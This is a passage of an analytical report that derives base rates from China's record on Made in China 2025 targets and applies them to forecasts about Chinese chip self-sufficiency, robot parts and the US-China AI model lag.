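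A better test is whether the factors predict anything new. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) applies the idea of home demand to AI. It argues that large demand lets firms cut costs and pay for research, that no single Western market can match China's demand, and that the United States and its allies will keep their lead only if they pool demand and production. If they keep their lead without doing so, home demand will have mattered less than Rhodium thinks.

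### Does fast-changing technology help the latecomer?

Lee published his theory in *Schumpeterian Analysis of Economic Catch-up* (2013), before Made in China 2025 existed, so he could not have fitted it to the plan's results. He measured how quickly a technology changes by the age of the patents that new patents cite. If they are mostly recent, the cycle is short and old knowledge soon loses its value. An established firm's experience then protects it less, and a latecomer has less to learn. Lee drew much of his evidence from South Korea and Taiwan, which caught up by moving into short-cycle fields such as electronics.

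The theory fits much of the Chinese record. Chinese firms did well in batteries, electric cars, phones and telecoms equipment, where products change every few years. They did badly in jet engines, machine tools and large farm machines, where decades-old experience still counts. AI models change faster than any of these, and Chinese firms trail by months.

Advanced chips are the main exception. Few industries change faster, yet China missed its targets there by a wide margin. Blaugher and colleagues blame that speed, writing that newcomers struggle to match the leaders' pace of innovation, whereas Lee reasons that rapid change helps newcomers. Ships and trains are exceptions in the other direction, since their technology changes slowly and China caught up anyway.

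It may matter whether new technology replaces old skills or adds to them. An electric motor makes much of a carmaker's knowledge of petrol engines irrelevant. A 5 nm process uses most of what engineers learned at 7 nm, so a firm that skipped a step has to go back and learn it. AI models also build on earlier ones, but researchers publish many of the methods, which makes the earlier steps easier to learn. Like the factors above, this amendment is weaker because it was made after the results were known. It can still be tested on humanoid robots, whose makers need both old skills, such as cutting precise gears, and new ones, such as training robots with AI.

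### How much do motives explain?

Planners wanted to steer companies and attract money, which gave them reason to aim high, but this motive alone can't explain the pattern. They had the same motive when they set dates, and those dates were not consistently too early or too late. They also had it in 2020, when they set a target for electric cars that was far too low.

Politics probably influenced particular targets. Blaugher and colleagues find that in industries where China was already strong, such as ships and high-speed rail, the targets mostly followed the existing direction of growth. In other industries, the drafters probably raised some market-share targets to match the plan's 70% goal, but this did not affect the dates.

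COMAC delivered about a fifth of the C919s it had planned for 2025, while the European regulator's timetable for approving the plane has held so far. Both were forecasting their own operations, which they knew well, but COMAC had customers and officials to impress, and the regulator gains nothing by promising an early date. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that inside knowledge does not prevent overly optimistic forecasts when the forecaster benefits from them. Tesla's missed target for humanoid robots suggests that the problem is not limited to Chinese companies.

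### Forecasts that change what happens

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies, predictions that come true because people act on them. A prediction can also fail because people act to prevent the predicted outcome. Official targets can have both effects.

Targets are deliberately self-fulfilling to some extent. After 2015, state investment through government funds rose more than fivefold in five years, according to Boullenois and colleagues, and local governments spent heavily on duplicate projects. Much of this spending was wasteful, but in electric cars and batteries it helped build more capacity than the planners had asked for. A target can therefore turn out too low partly because so many people believed in it and invested accordingly.

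Made in China 2025 helped provoke US restrictions that may have held back China's advanced chips after October 2022, but those restrictions cannot explain why China missed its 2020 chip target. By 2018 the United States had put tariffs on $50 billion of Chinese goods, explicitly citing industries in the plan. It also tightened its export controls and its screening of foreign investment. But the broadest controls came only in October 2022, and China's share of its own chip market had risen by less than one point between 2014 and 2020.

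For chipmaking machines, by contrast, the controls encouraged indigenization. The AI Futures Project quotes a Chinese chip executive who told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that no chipmaker had "ever dared" to use homegrown lithography machines. Two years later SMIC was testing one because it could no longer freely buy foreign ones. People who encouraged the controls by persuading Washington that China depended on foreign machines therefore helped to reduce that dependence.

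New export controls could make forecasts wrong again. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban sales of immersion machines to SMIC and four other Chinese chipmakers and stop foreign firms from servicing the machines they already own, according to Tom's Hardware. If it passes, existing forecasts of SMIC's output will probably prove too high, and forecasts of domestic machine sales too low. The RAND Forecasting Initiative said its lithography forecasts would inform proposals for this kind of policy, so an accurate crowd forecast might help bring about a policy that makes it wrong.

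One remedy is for forecasts to state the policy they assume, such as "if the controls stay as they are". Kott and Perconti deleted such conditions from their military forecasts to make them easier to score. That is reasonable when the question is whether a technology appeared, but in China's case the condition often decides the outcome.

### Are forecasts about China worse than other technology forecasts?

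Fye and colleagues (2013), whose study Kott and Perconti summarise, found that 38 to 39% of technology forecasts for the next ten years came true, but only 14% of longer-range forecasts did. China's 14 out of 40 targets, or 35%, is similar to the ten-year figure, but the two studies used different rules. Fye's team allowed an error of up to 30% of the forecast period in either direction, so a forecast counted as a failure if the technology arrived much earlier than predicted.

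Eight Green Book milestones have known dates and can be scored by that rule. The lunar samples, the Mars landing, satellite coverage and the cruise ship pass. The C919, the space station and graphene fail. The sales target for electric cars passes if Chinese brands reached it in 2022 rather than 2021. Four or five of the eight therefore pass, which is somewhat better than Fye's average. Without the space missions, which were probably already in preparation, one or two out of four pass.

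Kott and Perconti's own result was much more favourable. They gave 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020 an average accuracy of 0.76, although the forecasters had looked 20 to 30 years ahead. Their test was easier to pass, because a technology counted if any country had a working, tested system by 2020, if someone sold it, or if an army used it even experimentally. A forecast could also earn partial credit, and a technology that arrived early still counted. Other long-range studies they cite had similar results. In one from 1981, experts judged 18 scenarios for mental health care, and 13 of their judgements proved right 30 years later.

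They measured readiness because adoption depends on market conditions as well as the state of the technology. The Chinese record supports that distinction, since China met most of the Commission's targets for dates and counts but few of those for market shares. Forecasters everywhere may find it easier to predict whether a product will exist than who will sell it.

Accuracy also varies with the kind of technology. Kott and Perconti found an average accuracy of 0.87 for systems that gather or process information and 0.65 for physical ones, and a gap that large would rarely occur by chance. Accuracy was 0.95 for sensors but 0.50 for weapons that fire at targets in plain view. Albright (2002), which they summarise, examined forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, against fewer than half in every other field. Albright attributed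 this to falling costs and rising capabilities in computing, which were already visible in 1967 and continued for decades.

Estimates of China's AI lag from 2023 and 2024 were two to three times too long, even though by that reasoning AI should be easy to forecast. Most of them concerned the gap between American and Chinese models, and even if both improve steadily, a small change in either one's pace can double or halve that gap. It is therefore easier to forecast what the best Chinese model will be able to do next year than how many months it will trail the best American one.

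## What base rates follow for AI and robots?

Chinese planners were right about one time in ten when they forecast the market share domestic firms would win, and about two times in three when they forecast a date, a count or a total. Most current forecasts about Chinese AI chips and robot parts concern market share, so the lower rate is the starting point for judging them.

### Turning counts into probabilities

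Blaugher and colleagues gave a clear grade to 38 of the 40 targets they examined. China met 14 of those 38 (37%), including 3 of the 16 localization targets (19%). Both percentages count mixed results as not met.

Simple fractions mislead when there are few cases. China met none of its three chip targets, but that doesn't prove it can never meet one. The usual correction, which goes back to the French mathematician Laplace, adds one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss:

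estimate = (hits + 1) ÷ (cases + 2)

For localization targets, which had 3 hits in 16 cases, the rule gives (3 + 1) ÷ (16 + 2) = 22%. The rule assumes that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely before anyone looked at the cases. On that assumption, after *h* hits in *n* cases, the plausibility of a true rate *p* is proportional to p^h × (1 − p)^(n − h). The middle 90% of that curve is a reasonable interval for the true rate.

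| Type of target | Hits | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any graded target | 14 of 38 | 38% | 25–50% |
| Localization | 3 of 16 | 22% | 8–40% |
| States a percentage share | 2 of 21 | 13% | 4–26% |
| States a date, count or total | 12 of 17 | 68% | 50–84% |
| Any target, each industry counted once | 4.1 of 11 | 39% | 19–61% |
| Localization, each industry counted once | 1.5 of 8 | 25% | 7–49% |

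The estimates depend somewhat on grading. Counting each mixed result as half a hit raises the localization estimate from 22% to 31%. Removing the renewable energy target, which Chinese wind firms had met before the planners set it, lowers the estimate for percentage shares from 13% to 9%.

For the three chip targets alone, the formula gives 20%, with an interval from 1% to 53%. That class fits a question about chips best, but the interval is too wide to be much use, so it is better to start from a broader class and adjust.

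### Why seven aircraft targets are not seven cases

The formula treats each target as independent evidence, but the seven aircraft targets, all missed, were linked. Four of them (the narrowbody, the widebody, the airliner market share and the engine) depended on COMAC's programmes, and the other three largely on AVIC, China's other big state aircraft maker.

Statisticians estimate that *n* related cases provide as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, where *r* is the correlation between them. Seven targets count as seven independent cases if they are unrelated, 1.75 if their correlation is 0.5, and one if they always succeed or fail together. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is probably high because the seven targets share so many causes.

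The four space targets that China met have the same problem in the other direction, because one state programme achieved most of them. A fairer method counts each industry once and scores it by the fraction of its targets that China met. For localization, electric cars score 1, power equipment scores 0.5 and the other six industries score 0, for a total of 1.5 hits in eight cases. The estimates barely change, but the intervals become much wider.

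### How far short, and how late

A target that China misses can still be nearly right, so a forecaster also needs the typical progress ratio, the fraction of the planned gain in market share that was achieved. Electric cars passed their target. Chinese robot brands and airliners achieved about 0.7 of the planned gain, while farm machinery, high-end machine tools, medical imaging and chips achieved between 0 and 0.15. Chipmaking machines fall in between. The Korea Times (2026) cites estimates by the brokerage China Securities that the domestic share rose from 4.91% in 2018 to 19.92% in 2023, a third of the gain needed to reach the 50% planned for 2020.

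The median of these eight ratios is about 0.25, but only one case is near it. The others are either close to zero or at least 0.7. A forecaster therefore has to decide which group a new case belongs to, using the median only as a fallback.

The median slip ratio for the planners' dated goals is about 1, so a typical goal was met on time. That median includes goals for Moon samples and graphene powder. But where Chinese firms had to match a foreign product whose makers guard their know-how, the ratio was 1.4 for the C919 and will probably be between 1.2 and 2 for the engine and the widebody.

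Market analysts made smaller errors. IC Insights' chip forecasts, most of which looked five years ahead, missed by about two percentage points. But since 2019 the share being forecast has risen only 40% to 70% as much as the firm expected, so the simplest correction is to cut an analyst's forecast gain roughly in half. That correction would have failed for robots between 2020 and 2024, when Chinese brands gained share much faster than before. In a market changing that fast, an error of 10 to 15 percentage points is more realistic than two.

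IC Insights has made three forecasts since 2019 whose dates have passed, and none came true in full. For 0 of 3, the formula gives an estimated base rate of 20%, with the same wide interval as for the chip targets.

### 80% of chips by 2030

The boldest open forecast is the goal of 80% chip self-sufficiency by 2030, which 13 Chinese chip executives proposed. TrendForce relays a Nikkei report that Chinese companies supplied 33% in 2024. Reaching the goal requires a gain of 47 points in six years, or about 7.8 points a year.

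The reference class is targets that state a percentage share, with a rate of 13%. Three differences matter here:

- **The gain is very large.** Chinese robot brands gained almost seven points a year in their best four years. Even the generous count by Wei Shaojun, the Tsinghua professor, has China's chip share rising only about three points a year between 2013 and 2022.
- **Export controls help domestic suppliers.** Chinese chip buyers now have a reason to accept inferior domestic products, which they lacked before 2019.
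- **The measure is loose.** The executives' industry also produces the statistics, so it could reach 80% partly by changing what it counts.

The first difference outweighs the other two. A fair estimate of the chance that Chinese firms reach an 80% share in 2030 is about 3%, with a plausible range from 1% to 8%. If they make a quarter of the planned gain, their share will be 45% in 2030, and if they do as well as the robot makers, it will be 66%. Steady progress to 80% would put the share at about 57% in 2027. If it is above 50% that year, on the same definition, the estimate should rise to perhaps 15%.

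Goldman Sachs starts from a much lower figure, estimating that domestic suppliers met 14% of China's chip demand by value in 2024 and would meet 37% by 2030, according to The Korea Times. Halving the projected gain gives about 26%, so the chance of reaching 37% is roughly 20%. By that measure, reaching 80% by 2030 is practically impossible.

The executives also set two technical goals. All About Industries' *Self-Sufficient China Aims to Meet 80% of Its Own Chip Needs* argues that such milestones make this plan more operational than earlier ones that fell short. Milestones have the better record, but SMIC may already have met the first goal, stable production at 14 nm, if foreign machines count. The second is to build and test a 7 nm line that uses only Chinese equipment. At the C919's slip ratio of 1.4, that line would be finished in 2032 instead of 2030. The chance of meeting the 2030 date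 is perhaps 30%, and it is not lower because a test line is much easier to achieve than mass production.

### Two-thirds of advanced chips by 2035

Goldman Sachs forecasts that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035 (Li 2026, *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand*). *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (Financial News, 2026) reports that the bank expects China to need 619,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2035, and its factories to supply 410,000. Supply would grow by 46% a year and demand by 17%, which would shrink the shortage from 92% of demand in 2025 to 34% in 2035.

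Those growth rates imply a supply of only about 9,000 wafers a month in 2025, although SMIC's first advanced factory alone probably had a capacity of 35,000. Goldman therefore seems to multiply the number of wafers by the yield, the share of chips that work. It puts SMIC's yield at 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035.

This makes the forecast very sensitive to yield. If yields stop at 50%, supply in 2035 falls to about 273,000 wafers, or 44% of demand. The forecast is just as sensitive to demand. If demand grows by 25% a year instead of 17%, the same 410,000 wafers will cover only about a third of demand.

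Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks* reports that the bank assumes SMIC will add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity each year until 2031, then 20,000 a year. That would give SMIC at most about 415,000 wafers a month by 2035, or 310,000 after allowing for yield. Other Chinese firms would have to supply at least 100,000 more.

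The closest reference class is analysts' forecasts of China's chip share, which gives a base rate of 20%. Applying IC Insights' progress ratios would give a 2035 share between 31% and 49%. The ten-year horizon and the need to triple yields are both reasons to put the chance below 20%.

On the past record alone, the forecast has about a 10% chance of coming true, but there are two reasons to put it higher. The forecast doesn't depend on Chinese lithography machines, because the factories can keep using the ASML machines they own. Yu (2026) makes a similar distinction in the title *China's advanced-chip gap could close well before its lithography gap does*. Goldman has also been raising its estimates, and its figure for Chinese chip investment in 2030 is now 79% higher than it was a year earlier.

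SMIC's yield is the earliest check on the forecast. Goldman's assumptions imply that SMIC will produce roughly 90,000 to 140,000 good wafers a month by 2030, a third to a half of the demand the bank expects. A US ban on servicing SMIC's existing immersion machines would sharply reduce that estimate.

### Robot parts

Chinese planners missed their 2025 target of a 70% share for Chinese-made robot parts. The share was about 30%, so the question now is how late they will reach the target. Reaching 70% by 2030 would take gains of about 6.7 points a year, almost exactly as fast as Chinese robot brands gained share from 2020 to 2024.

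Few cases show whether China later meets a target it has missed. It missed three 2020 targets for Chinese suppliers' share of the home market, in chips, chipmaking machines and robots. By 2025 it had met only the one for robots, where Chinese brands' share passed 50% in 2024. Under the formula, one success in three gives a 40% chance of meeting a missed target within five years, with an interval from 10% to 75%.

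The chance for robot parts is probably lower, around 20%. Blaugher and colleagues report that China imports half of its advanced sensors and 70% of its actuators, as well as screws and gear-making equipment. Demand from humanoid makers could speed up indigenization, because parts makers improve as they produce more. The most useful indicator is the planetary roller screw, which China still mostly imported in 2023. If Chinese makers held half that market by 2028, the estimate should roughly double. It should also rise if the official count measured the number of parts instead of their value, since Chinese firms do best in cheaper grades.

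### The AI lag

Planners' market-share targets are a poor reference class for AI models, but there is a record of how far Chinese models have lagged US ones. Epoch AI estimates that the lag averaged seven months in 2023–25 and, for open-weight models, was four months in early 2026.

On Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025), 101 forecasters predicted the American lead in AI on 1 January 2027. Their median forecasts were 2.4 months on a test of AI research skills, 2.9 months on a hard mathematics test and 3.1 months on a broader measure. These look slightly too low. Raschka's count stood at 93 days on 3 December 2026, and without a stronger Chinese release it will reach 122 days, or four months, by 1 January. The chance that the lead on a broad measure exceeds 3.1 months is about 80%, though a new Chinese flagship model in December could quickly lower it.

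Harder tests tend to give longer lags. FutureSearch cites a US government evaluation that put DeepSeek's V4 Pro eight months behind. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives 6 to 18 months as the historical range of the lag for open models.

The 2023–25 average and the shorter lags of 2026 together suggest a lag of about six months on public indices at the end of 2027, with a likely range of three to 11 months. The estimate rises with the new limits on overseas computing but falls with Chinese labs' record of getting strong results from limited resources. These figures imply about a 20% chance that the lag will reach nine months, as forecast.

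At a Beijing summit in January 2026, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company taking the lead in AI within three to five years at "below 20 percent", as Liu reported in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*. He added that even 20% was very optimistic. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* describes another panelist, Yao Shunyu of Tencent, as very optimistic, while Tang Jie of Zhipu doubted that the gap with the US had narrowed at all.

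Laplace's rule probably overstates the chance of a Chinese lead. After *n* years without an event, it puts the chance of at least one in the next *k* years at k ÷ (n + k + 1). Chinese firms did not take the lead in any year from 2023 to 2026, which gives 38% over three years and 50% over five. But the rule starts by assuming that a Chinese lead was as likely as not, and four consecutive years of the same race are not four independent cases. It also leaves out the gap in resources. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports an estimate from the summit that American computing infrastructure is 10 to 100 times bigger than China's. A chance of 10 to 15% fits better and agrees with Lin, though executives short of chips have some reason to sound pessimistic.

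### What else is due by 2035

In September 2026, Chinese planners released the 2026–2030 plan for electronics manufacturing, which puts chips first among its tasks. Chi (2026), in *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan*, reports two numerical targets for 2030: industry revenue above 30 trillion yuan and research spending at 3.5% of revenue. Whether or not they intended it, the planners have moved away from self-sufficiency rates, which China usually missed, to the kind of target it usually met.

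The revenue target looks easy to meet. It requires about 10 trillion yuan more revenue, or growth of roughly 8% a year, and revenue grew 18.5% in the first half of 2026. Meeting it would also show little about indigenization, because the total includes revenue from foreign-owned factories in China.

The record includes only one capacity forecast, made by SEMI in 2018, and it came true. That gives an estimated success rate of 67% for such forecasts, with an interval from 22% to 97%. The consultancy Yole expects China to have 30% of the world's contract chipmaking capacity by 2030, up from 21%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China could be the world's top semiconductor foundry hub by 2030*. Current demand supports Yole's forecast. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, reports that Chinese factories making older chips ran at full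 capacity and raised prices in the first half of 2026.

| Forecast | Due | Rate in the reference class | Adjusted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI lead of 3.1 months or less | January 2027 | No Chinese lag under 4 months in 2023–25 | 20% |
| CXMT meets 40% of China's demand for high-bandwidth memory (Goldman) | 2028 | 20%, analysts' chip forecasts | 15% |
| A Chinese firm takes the lead in AI models | 2029–31 | 38–50%, but misleading | 10–15% |
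| 80% chip self-sufficiency (executives) | 2030 | 13%, share targets | 3% |
| 37% of chip demand by value (Goldman) | 2030 | 20%, analysts' chip forecasts | 20% |
| 70% of key robot parts, five years late | 2030 | 40%, missed targets made good | 20% |
| 30% of world contract chipmaking capacity (Yole) | 2030 | 67%, one case | 65% |
| 30 trillion yuan of electronics revenue | 2030 | 68%, dates, counts and totals | 85% |
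| 66% of demand for advanced chips (Goldman) | 2035 | 20%, analysts' chip forecasts | 15% |

The last column is a judgement, and someone else could defend figures half or twice as large for most rows.

Some forecasts are too vague to include. GMT8 Press' *China's wafer foundry capacity and chip supply will meet core sovereignty needs* reports that Morgan Stanley expects this around 2028, but "core sovereignty needs" has no agreed measure. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, expects China to close the gap in making the most advanced chips by about 2030, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Path to Advanced Chipmaking Machines by 2030, According to Nvidia CEO* (2026). If that means matching TSMC's newest process, the chance is under 5%, because SMIC is at least six years behind at 5 nm and has no production EUV machine. Huang also has an interest in the forecast, because export controls reduce Nvidia's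 sales in China and the company benefits if Washington believes the controls are futile.

### Does the record apply to AI at all?

A sceptic could say that no past case resembles AI, because software is easy to copy, export controls on this scale are new, and AI may speed up engineering, which trains and aircraft could not do.

The argument about copying is right for AI models, so their lag needs its own base rate, but it is much weaker for the chips and software they run on. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, argue that manufacturing capacity is a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than chip design. Expanding that capacity requires the same slow work on yields and machines that held up China's earlier chip targets. Some software is also hard to replace. Li (2026), in *China's IC design boom nears CNY1 trillion*, reports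 that the industry's sales are ahead of schedule but that it lacks control of the software and developer community Nvidia has built around its chips.

The hardware limit shows most clearly in training. Forecasters on Metaculus' *How many months after a Western actor trains a 1e26 FLOP model* (2023) expected a Chinese developer to reach a training run of 10^26 operations 11.6 months after a Western one. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI had passed that mark by February 2025. Ten months later, Epoch's highest estimate for a Chinese model was 1.5 × 10^25, about a seventh of that. The lag in training compute therefore looked likely to exceed the forecast, though the lag in model scores stayed short.

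In a related Metaculus forecast, *If at least one frontier AI model has been trained* (2024), 27 forecasters gave a 71% chance that a Chinese frontier model would have been trained mainly on Chinese chips by 1 January 2027. That probability looks high given Moonshot's reliance on rented Nvidia chips, but the question could still resolve yes under a lenient definition of "frontier".

Export controls have changed the pace of indigenization. The domestic share of chipmaking machines grew by about three percentage points a year from 2018 to 2023, and by ten points in 2025 on the industry association's count. Forecasts for these machines should therefore give more weight to cases since 2019. But China has been cut off before, and it tested its first atomic bomb four years after losing Soviet help.

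The argument about engineering speed is the hardest to answer because the evidence on it is recent. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert predicted AI would score 14% on a set of difficult programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. It also reports that models soon outpaced most near-term forecasts. If similar progress shortens design work, engineers could find better chip layouts or debug a lithography machine sooner.

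Faster design would help less with the steps that delayed China most, such as flying an airliner's certification tests or running wafers through a chip factory to learn why they fail. American and Dutch engineers will also have AI's help, probably from better models. AI should therefore bring Chinese machines sooner more reliably than it raises Chinese market shares.

A forecaster can allow for this doubt without discarding the record, by weighing two estimates:

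chance = w × (chance if the record holds) + (1 − w) × (chance if it does not)

Based on the record alone, the forecast of 66% in advanced chips by 2035 has about a 10% chance of coming true. If there is a one in four probability that AI sharply speeds up chipmaking, and the forecast would then have a 30% chance, the overall chance is 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%, the figure in the table. The record should get more weight for forecasts due by 2030, because Chinese firms would have to order most of the machines and build most of the factories before any such speed-up had much effect.
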